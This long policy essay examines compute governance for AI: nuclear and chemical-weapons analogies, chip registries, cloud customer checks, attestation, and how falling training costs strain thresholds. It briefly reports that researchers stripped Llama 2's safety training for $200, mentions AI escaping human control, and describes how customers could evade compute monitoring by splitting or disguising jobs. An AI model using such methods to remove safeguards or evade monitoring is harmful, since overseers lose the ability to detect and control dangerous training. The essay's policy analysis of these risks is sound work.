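*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2025, argues that the comparison fails at a more basic level. It describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, in which some countries control a necessary input and supply it only to buyers who promise not to build weapons. This works if nobody can get the input elsewhere, most countries can do without unrestricted access to it, and there is a clear line between having the dangerous thing and not having it. The commentary claims that AI meets none of these conditions.

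On supply, it argues that AI has no real counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones. Slightly older chips are already useful, and better algorithms can replace some of the hardware.

According to the commentary, AI is also far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear energy provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important geopolitical use is in weapons. AI is useful in almost every industry, so a country would lose much more by giving up access to AI than by giving up nuclear technology. Governments do not regulate physics degrees as weapons, even though a degree, like AI, might help someone build one.

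Finally, the commentary argues that even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's strategic position, whereas an old and crude AI model is simply less useful than a new one. If freely available models a little behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the best ones will prevent few of the uses that matter. The commentary instead recommends bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

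Supporters of compute governance respond mainly to the supply argument. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reports that goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while some steps in making AI chips have between one and three. By that measure, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. The centre also reports that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls need not apply to most computers. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them uncompetitive. In September 2024, he thought smuggling was relatively small and a rival supply chain was years if not decades away.

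The commentary describes this concentration as temporary, but it is hard to predict whether it will last through the next decade. A thousand smuggled chips would take years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a government can tolerate some smuggling if it only wants to supervise the most powerful models, but not if it wants to ban a capability permanently.

Computers have many more uses than enriched uranium, and a concentrated supply chain doesn't change that. Very few people are worse off because they can't keep enriched uranium at home, but an inspector who wrongly denies a company or university the use of a large computer may stop a great deal of harmless work. This is a good reason to prefer reporting and inspection to outright denial for a technology with so many uses.

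The point about strategic value depends on what AI becomes. The commentary concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, and so separate those who have it from those who don't as sharply as nuclear weapons do. It calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Many people who want nuclear-style controls want them because they expect such a system, so this disagreement is largely about forecasts.

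### An agency and a treaty for AI

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, has the most developed proposal for copying the nuclear institutions. Its International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether companies and countries follow them, and share the benefits of AI with countries that have little AI of their own. The IAEA similarly combines oversight with promoting peaceful nuclear energy. Government institutes that test AI models would start by agreeing on common methods, and regular summits would turn these into standards. Remote monitoring would follow, and eventually inspectors would visit the largest data centres.

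The agency's counterpart to the NPT would be a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A registry would track each chip from factory to data centre to destruction, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. Auditors would then check samples, and whoever was last responsible for a missing chip would be held accountable for it.

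Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have said that countries do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence about the danger, and that training needs enormous buildings even if its product is a file. He considers the IAEA remarkably successful and notes that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it. The agency developed slowly and did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. Disagreements over inspections have often obstructed arms control, as in the 1963 dispute over how many a nuclear test ban should allow.

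He acknowledges the drawbacks. Excluded countries would have a reason to smuggle chips, build their own industry or find methods that need less compute. They might also resent a division between countries allowed to have the technology and countries denied it, as many resent the NPT. China would probably stay out at first because of its rivalry with the United States and American worries about espionage. Without China, the agreement would be much closer to an allied export cartel than to a worldwide safety regime.

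The agreement would reward governments for supervising their AI developers closely, which a dictatorship may find easier than a democracy does. Unless membership also required independent courts or a similar check, a government could qualify for chips by building the kind of authoritarian control that opponents fear.

### State ownership and secret ideas

The IAEA's restraint is a poor guide to how governments treat their own citizens. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of all fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies could run such plants only as the commission's contractors, and inventors could not patent anything useful solely for making fissile material or atomic weapons. The AI equivalent would be a government that owned every large training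 cluster and decided who could use it.

Congress relaxed this after a few years. A 1954 act let companies own reactors under licence, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel. The original act had no expiry date, and Congress changed it mostly because it wanted a private nuclear power industry. Companies that hope to sell AI would press for a similar change, but private citizens who objected to the secrecy had no industry to lobby for them.

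The secrecy lasted much longer. Information normally becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Under the 1946 act, however, "restricted data", which included the design of atomic weapons and the production of fissile material, was secret from the moment it existed unless the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On a literal reading, a physicist with no government job who worked out something about bombs could break the law by publishing it. The maximum penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States was death. The 1954 act kept the category, which is still in force.

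The main test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had used only public sources, interviews and tours of nuclear plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, prohibited publication. He recognised that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom. But he wrote that if he wrongly ruled against the government and nuclear war followed, "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot".

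The order lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The magazine published the article in its November issue. Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the government can constitutionally treat a private person's ideas as secret from birth.

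Judge Warren's reasoning would apply to almost any claim about a large enough catastrophe, however uncertain. His ruling also did not keep the information secret, because several people could put it together independently. Rules for AI could face the same problem. Although chips are physical, the algorithms that reduce the need for them are ideas, and a government that relies on a hardware threshold will have a reason to stop people from publishing better algorithms. Some proposals for worldwide limits on training already include limits on AI research.

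American controls on uranium affected a small number of companies and laboratories, but the secrecy rules could apply to anyone who knew enough physics. A compute regime that regulated only hardware would avoid repeating the secrecy rules, which were the worse part of the American record. Limiting the regime to hardware would become harder as hardware became less important.

### Inspecting private chemical plants

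Chemicals may be a better comparison than uranium, because private companies make them everywhere and nearly all their uses are harmless. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, with no exemption for great powers. It has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

The convention groups chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them, and sets different thresholds for each group. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of it in a year must be declared to the inspectorate, and above ten tonnes the inspectors can visit. A bottle of it in a laboratory is far below either threshold.

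A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. This raised a constitutional problem in the United States, where the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. The convention therefore requires a country to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches. Under the 1998 American law that implements the convention, a plant's owner can refuse to let inspectors in, and the government then needs a warrant from a judge. For a challenge inspection, the government must show probable cause, as in a criminal case.

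American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to shape its inspection rules. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. That treaty still has no inspectorate. AI companies will probably have a similar influence on whether anyone can inspect their data centres, so it may help to involve them before the rules are fixed.

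These protections can also make inspections less effective. The American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and a country with something to hide could use a similar rule. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later held its forces responsible for further chemical attacks. Inspecting declared plants did little to help because the Syrian government had lied in its declaration.

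The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows how a broad rule can be used against people it was never meant to cover. It applies to any toxic chemical unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, and the American law copied this definition. Federal prosecutors then used the law against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond received a six-year sentence. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. A compute law that covered any machine capable of training AI would invite similar prosecutions, even if every legislator who voted for it had only data centres in mind.

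## Which computers a regime has to cover

A compute regime passes the test of reach if the law can distinguish the machines that train the most powerful models from home computers, and if that distinction lasts. At present the two are easy to tell apart. How long this remains true depends mostly on how quickly better methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

### Industrial and personal computing

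The usual figures on this separation are out of date. The estimate that AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips is for 2022, before most of the boom in AI data centres, so the share is probably higher now. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that renting enough computing for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least $100 million, more than any individual, university laboratory or start-up could afford. But the price in their footnote is for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. At the same rates, a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost about $520 million.

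Computing has become cheaper since then. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), better hardware has multiplied the compute a dollar can buy by about 1.5 each year for six decades. At that pace, the $520 million run would cost roughly $170 million by the end of 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, but even if it were far off, the run would still cost far more than any household could afford.

No known training run had reached the 10^26 threshold when the United States introduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably passed it by now, and that the compute used for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. Those runs still take place in industrial buildings. Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence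 Research Institute, who wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. Barnett considers training across scattered hardware one of the main ways this concentration could stop mattering, though Sastry and colleagues (2024) thought such training infeasible on a massive scale.

Faster home computers will not bring households over the 10^26-operation threshold any time soon. A top gaming card, the most powerful AI hardware that many people own, can sustain perhaps 8 × 10^13 operations per second. Even if cards at the same price became 1.5 times faster every year, it would take about 26 years before one of them could complete 10^26 operations within a year. A lower threshold is much more likely than faster hardware to bring home computers under the rules.

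### The expansion argument

The opponents' fear of an ever-lower threshold rests on four steps:

1. The purpose of a regime is to keep some fixed, dangerous capability out of unregulated hands.
2. The compute needed for that capability falls every year as methods improve.
3. The government therefore has to keep lowering its threshold.
4. In time, the threshold falls to what a personal computer can do.

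Barnett accepts most of this, even though he supports controls. He says a training threshold works only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and while any model that can be trained below the threshold is harmless. If a catastrophically dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold allows, the government has to lower the threshold. His end point is the day when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train such a model.

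Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would then probably become infeasible, while the opponents think the state would carry on and regulate home computers. Both outcomes are compatible with the four steps, because a government that can no longer achieve its aim with narrow rules may either give up or adopt broad ones. Its courts and voters will strongly influence which it chooses.

### How soon one gaming card would be enough

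Suppose that some capability takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. That is a twentieth of the compute behind GPT-4 and a hundredth of the American threshold. For one gaming card, the calculation is:

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 400 years

The assumed speed is about right for Nvidia's RTX 5090. Nvidia lists the card's peak as roughly 2.1 × 10^14 operations per second in a number format common in training, so the example assumes a utilisation of just under 40%. This is optimistic, because the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory and a run of this size would normally need many times that.

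If the required compute falls by a factor of *g* every year, a person with *n* cards could complete the run within a year after a wait of

ln(400 ÷ *n*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

The table gives the wait in years for several rates and numbers of cards.

| Yearly fall in required compute | 1 card | 8 cards | 100 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 3-fold | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 6-fold | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
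| 16-fold | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

These waits hold only if the cards never improve. If they also became 1.5 times faster each year, the wait for one card would drop from 5.5 to 4.0 years at the threefold rate, and from 3.3 to 2.7 years at the sixfold rate. Without better cards, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 9.6 years to reach a single card at the threefold rate and 5.9 years at the sixfold rate.

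The last column matters most for the next few years. A hundred such cards would cost up to $250,000, which a small company or a university department might afford. At the threefold rate, they would be enough after about 15 months. A government determined to keep this capability out of unregulated hands would have to supervise thousands of small organisations well before it needed to supervise computers in people's homes.

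### Conflicting estimates of efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Two estimates of this rate from December 2025 differ by up to a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data at different sizes, so the differences showed how much capability extra compute buys. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. The best models were also gaining about 0.297 units a year that growth in compute did not explain. To buy that gain with compute alone, a developer would need more of it by a factor of

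e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a fixed capability was therefore falling about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three families. Separately, they imply yearly factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The other estimate comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. For each level of capability, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier one. The median slope is a 16-fold fall each year in the compute needed, while an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200. Some commenters on the online post thought the method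 overestimated the rate, partly because developers tune small models to do well on the tests.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold when their error margins are included. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". These estimates are too uncertain to support a precise date for the home computer. But even at a twofold rate, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, one card would be enough for the 10^24 capability in less than nine years, which is shorter than many technology laws stay in force.

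### Whether the savings carry over to small machines

A gaming card running for a year performs about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. The estimates above come largely from much bigger runs, and the savings may be smaller for a run as small as the gaming card's.

Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they did not have enough data to check. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this assumption by training models with older and newer methods at several scales. Epoch AI describes one comparison, in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Most of the other improvements saved little compute at any scale. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from a few inventions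 that help mainly in large runs, and someone with one card will benefit less from them. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about larger runs are extrapolations.

Better training data probably accounts for much of the rest, and some of that data comes from larger models. In a technique called distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example retained 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. A government that prevented anyone from training larger models would therefore remove one way to train small ones with less compute. The size of this effect is uncertain, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress.

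*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also supports the opponents. It finds that the most advanced models improve mainly because developers use more compute, while better techniques have their largest effects on less advanced models, which are the ones that matter here. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The best methods are partly trade secrets, so an amateur may have to wait years for them.

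A cap on compute could change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit, researchers might find methods that make much better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the past bias towards large runs would be a poor guide to progress under a strict regime. Sastry and colleagues doubt that thresholds would add much to the incentive to use less compute, because companies already save a great deal of money by doing so.

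The computing needed for a given capability cannot keep falling this fast indefinitely. If it fell sixfold every year, a training run that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take about six hours on a gaming card in ten years. There is presumably some minimum, but nobody knows what it is, so a law that relies on its being high is risky.

### Does the threshold have to fall?

The argument applies to a regime meant to deny people a fixed capability. A regulator who only wants to supervise the leading developers, as under current European and American laws, can instead raise the threshold as the best models take more compute.

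Supporters who give this answer have to accept that older capabilities, including dangerous ones, will escape supervision. If the first model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon took 10^26 FLOP to train, the regulator would see it early. But if the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by a factor of six each year, someone with a hundredth of the compute could train one about two and a half years later. If it fell by a factor of three each year, that would take a little over four years.

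Home computers have already exceeded a legal threshold in the United States. In the 1990s, the government restricted exports of fast computers because foreign governments could use them to design weapons. The rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in about fifty countries, including Russia, China and India. In 1999, Apple released a desktop computer that exceeded that limit, the Power Mac G4, and advertised it as a supercomputer in a commercial that showed tanks. The government raised the threshold several times rather than regulate desktop computers, and by 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS.

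This precedent is encouraging because it shows that governments can loosen a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, but it gives little idea of how they would act if they were frightened of the computers. The export rules were meant to preserve a lead over other countries, and they never restricted what Americans could own. Computer companies also lobbied hard to keep their foreign customers. If officials had believed that one Power Mac could kill a million people, they would have found it much harder to raise the limit.

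A 1997 law made the president wait 180 days after telling Congress before a higher threshold could take effect, so the rules were slow to loosen in a fast-moving market. A compute law could instead let the regulator raise the threshold alone, but allow only the legislature to lower it or extend the law to consumer hardware. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, since an outdated threshold can be too strict as well as too loose. With this restriction, an annual review would let the rules keep up with the technology without letting officials extend them to new groups of people on their own.

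### Buying time and building defences

Some supporters want to keep a particular capability from spreading and present the regime as a way to delay it. Even two or three years might be enough for governments to agree on further measures or for researchers to learn how to make such systems safe. On this view, the expansion argument is correct but not very damaging, because the controls would end before they reached personal computers. Anyone who defends a regime this way concedes that hardware controls eventually fail, and so has a good reason to put an expiry date in the law. Without one, a temporary measure might well become permanent once the delay was over.

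A government could try to extend the delay by slowing down the research that makes training cheaper. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on AI research, and the strict agreement his plan is based on combines them with compute thresholds. He mentions tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would keep the rules away from home computers by extending them to people and their ideas, but compute governance was supposed to avoid repeating that part of nuclear history. A regime that covered only a few hundred buildings could still reach too far if it made everyone who understood machine learning answer to inspectors.

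Sastry and colleagues propose a different approach for risky capabilities that fall below the threshold. They expect many of these to become achievable on hardware that no regulator can supervise, and recommend using the large, supervised computers to prepare. For example, an advanced model might find and help repair weaknesses in widely used software before weaker models on home computers could exploit them. This policy would make it unnecessary to lower the threshold, but the capability would still spread, so the defence would have to be ready in time. That seems plausible for software. It is harder to be confident about a new pathogen, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people, and harder still about AI that might escape human control.

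A politician who promises to prevent an AI capability forever through hardware rules alone, and never to regulate ordinary computers, probably cannot keep both promises.

### Running a model that already exists

The worked example is about training, which takes far more hardware than running the finished model. According to Barnett, training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a copy takes only a few. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive.

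When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without waiting for training to become cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. The real gap may have been somewhat longer, since developers often optimise small models for particular tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, from January to May 2026, the best models with published weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones. These larger models generally need more than one card. *How far behind are open models* compares results on private tests and suggests that the gap may be almost twice as long as public tests indicate. Even then, it would be about eight months, much less than the years in most of the calculations above.

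Published weights are also easy to alter. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for $200, using one graphics card. No training threshold would have applied to work on that scale.

If a model with published weights turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, a government could stop people from using it only by controlling every machine that could run it, including gaming computers. Barnett therefore considers it far easier to prevent such models from being trained than to contain them. A rule on publishing weights would be narrower than a ban on training, because it would apply only to the developers of the most capable models. But it would leave the public more dependent on those developers, which many defenders of open models fear.

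Training thresholds have another weakness. Many current models can give better answers by working on a problem for longer or attempting it several times. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the European threshold and the revoked American order count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. As an illustration, he suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one system might take only 10^24 in another that does much more computing each time someone uses it. He offers no measurement to support these numbers. He considers training thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve attention, but insufficient on their own.

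Heavy computation after training does not necessarily mean the rules must cover more computers. Barnett observes that reaching a dangerous level this way might take so much hardware that only large clusters could do it, and the regime would already be monitoring those. But inspectors would need to know more about what the clusters were doing. A training run is one long job for one company, while a cluster that serves a finished model may be answering questions from millions of people. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. Monitoring queries would also miss anyone who runs a model on a home computer, because those queries never pass through a cloud company.

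## What a monitoring authority needs to know

An authority that enforces a threshold on training runs needs to know who controls a large cluster, whether the cluster is training a model and how many operations the job takes. It doesn't need to read the training data, let alone the questions people ask a finished model. Whether a government can limit itself to this information depends on its methods and on what the law forbids. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research, for example, it has to find out what researchers are doing instead of just counting operations.

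The table shows what the main methods could reveal in the forms that supporters usually propose.

| Method | Who keeps the record | Who receives it | What it can reveal about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Regulator | Who owns data-centre chips, nearly always a company |
| Know-your-customer check | Cloud company | Police or regulator, on request | Names, addresses, payment details, times of access |
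| Billing and usage records | Cloud company | Regulator, for the largest customers | How much computing a customer rents, and when |
| Classification of jobs | Cloud company | Regulator, if a job looks reportable | What kind of work a customer does |
| Site inspection | Inspectors | Regulator or international agency | Little, apart from who works in the building |
| Attested log | The chips themselves | Regulator | Almost nothing, if it discloses only one answer |
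| Auditors inside a company | Company and auditors | Whoever appoints the auditors | Employees' messages and work, and users' conversations unless the rules exclude them |

A registry of data-centre chips would contain very little about anyone's private life, but it would not show what the chips were being used for. If it also covered gaming cards, it would list the households that own them.

### Who is renting the chips

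President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. Developers of the largest models had to report their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected the model weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order did not explain how anyone would check the developers' reports.

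The order also required the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The department's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), combined this duty with an older plan to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to hide.

Under the proposal, a cloud company would have to collect every foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. It would also log the time of each visit and the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, which often give a rough location. If the customer was a business, the company would have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it. The department decided against collecting national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

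The cloud company would keep most of these records, and the police could ask for them. The department would receive yearly descriptions of each company's procedures and a report whenever a foreign customer's job could train a large model that could be used for hacking. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* explains that companies would have to file the training reports within fifteen days and include the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, and the security of the weights. The rule counted deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a company could not avoid reporting by choosing not to find out.

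The identity checks had no minimum size and covered free trials, small virtual servers and proxy services. A student in France who rented a server for a personal website would go through the same check as a business renting 50,000 chips. The department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 American firms would have to carry out the checks. The upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud computing. US citizens and people living in the United States were exempt, but a cloud company would first need enough information to tell who was exempt.

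This breadth came from concern about hackers, who can do a lot of damage with one cheap server. A rule limited to frontier AI could exempt the student. BSA, a software industry group, asked the department to require training reports only above a defined, very large amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues also limit their proposal to frontier AI, but they would extend it to American customers, since a dangerous model could come from inside the country.

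Later in 2024, the department proposed a separate rule for American developers. It would apply to owners of very large clusters and, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*, to anyone who carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. They would report every quarter. The law firm Freshfields says the required disclosures would include training activities, cybersecurity measures and the results of deliberate attempts to find flaws. These would reveal much more than a customer's address, but Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies.

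President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The older order on hackers survived, but the Department of Commerce had not finalised the cloud rule by March 2025.

### Estimating the type and size of a job

A customer's name doesn't show whether the customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud company can usually work this out from technical records it already keeps, without opening the customer's files. Their evidence includes interviews with six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024.

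The best place to start is the cloud company's billing records, which show how many chips each customer has paid for and for how long. Customers who give a false name can still hardly falsify the number of chips they use. Someone with eight chips cannot train a frontier model in any reasonable time, so the company can rule out almost all of its customers from these records alone.

For the few that remain, it can calculate the largest amount of computing they could possibly have done. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds:

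2 × 10^4 × 10^15 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

This is just above the American threshold. But at 40% utilisation, the total would be about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

The company can take measurements to find out which figure is closer. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions the chips have executed, and power consumption and memory traffic allow rougher estimates. Even an exact count sets only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several smaller jobs.

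The pattern of activity helps tell these cases apart. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks. They exchange data in regular patterns but send little outside the cluster. A cluster that serves a finished model keeps receiving questions and sending answers. Heim and colleagues suggest that the company ask large customers what their jobs are, compare the answers with the measurements and investigate any mismatch.

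In one experiment, software identified which of ten model designs a job used with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so the software would probably do worse in a commercial data centre. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If 20 out of 10,000 large jobs in a year were reportable training runs, and the software misjudged 5% of both the reportable jobs and the rest, it would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 499 others. If the cloud company passed on every alert, the regulator would mostly be collecting information about customers with nothing to report. The experiment also shows that usage data can reveal trade secrets, since developers often keep their model designs private.

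A customer can try to disguise a job, though this will probably slow it down. The customer can also train a model at one cloud company, save the weights and continue at another, so that neither company sees a run above the threshold. Banks have the same problem with people who split a large payment into small ones. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total, and combining reports from different cloud companies. To combine them, a central office would need to know who was renting large clusters across the industry.

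The method also works best when the cloud company and the developer are separate businesses. Many leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, so a regulator would rely on records kept by the business it was checking.

### Proofs that disclose a single answer

A regulator may not trust a developer's own logs, and the developer may not want to hand them over. Attestation could help with both problems. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement that a chip produces about its identity, state or use.

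Many recent processors, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. A program can run there without the machine's operator being able to read or change it. If the law required developers to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP, the proof could work as follows:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a short program that adds up the operations in a job's log and compares the total with the threshold.
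2. The program runs in the protected area.
3. The processor signs the result, along with a digital fingerprint of the program, using a secret key from the factory.
4. The regulator checks the signature with a matching public key from the manufacturer.

The regulator would learn that the agreed program had run and whether the answer was yes or no, but not the total, the model's design or anything about the training data.

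A regulator could combine several yes-or-no answers to learn more than any one of them reveals. If it could choose a new threshold for each question, it would need only seven questions to find the size of a run between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP to within about 4%. The law would therefore have to limit the questions the regulator can ask as well as the answers it receives.

The proof is also only as reliable as the log. The proof cannot show that the developer has no other chips, or that two small jobs were not halves of a larger one. Anyone who extracted the secret key from a processor could sign false answers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. They considered proofs about training less explored than proofs about finished models. One proposed method of proving which data a developer had used still required showing sensitive data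 to the verifier.

Monitoring is hardest when a government is trying to cheat. Choussat and Khoja (2026) want an international slowdown soon, but in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* they do not dispute that the available tools would be too weak against a state willing to attack the hardware.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven.

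Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical calculation. Every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, including how the inspections would work, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

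Daley expects a similar problem if the United States and China ever agree to declare their largest training runs to each other. To check a declaration, monitors might ask about chip numbers, utilisation and network traffic. The same data could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which data centres do military work. If the two sides share less data to protect these secrets, each will be less certain that the other is not cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets.

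Better technology may not end this cycle. Software that is good at detecting a forbidden training run will also be good at inferring other things from the same data, and a rival can store the data until it has better software. Even a series of simple attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley proposes "filterability", which means separating the answer about compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley says that whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state is conjecture.

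How much inspectors have to see also depends on the technology. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos and fermenters. Silos are easy to recognise from a distance, while fermenters can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A training cluster is nearly as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter it can do both permitted and forbidden work.

Daley's argument is much stronger as a warning about treaties than as an objection to monitoring large training runs within one country. Nearly all the secrets it concerns belong to governments and companies. The logs of a training cluster contain little about private citizens, and few people lose any liberty if a regulator learns how often a laboratory runs experiments. A country's own regulator also isn't looking for weaknesses, as a foreign army might be.

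The demand for more certainty could still subject more citizens to monitoring. Suppose a regulator checks only customers who rent more than 10,000 chips, then discovers that someone trained a forbidden model by splitting the work among fifty smaller accounts. The obvious response is to check smaller customers, and after another failure the regulator may want to check even smaller ones. Unlike Khrushchev, who could refuse a fourth inspection, a cloud company's customers would have to rely on courts and legislators to refuse further checks on their behalf.

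Stored data is a problem within a country too. The Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to keep customer records for at least two years after an account closed or the customer last used it, but set no deadline for deleting them. A law meant to protect privacy would also need a maximum retention period.

A legislature could decide in advance how much doubt to accept. It might exempt customers below a certain size from monitoring, knowing that some training runs would go unnoticed, much as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because they could not agree how to verify a ban on them. People who think a single missed run could cause a catastrophe are likely to keep asking for more monitoring.

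### Auditors inside a few companies

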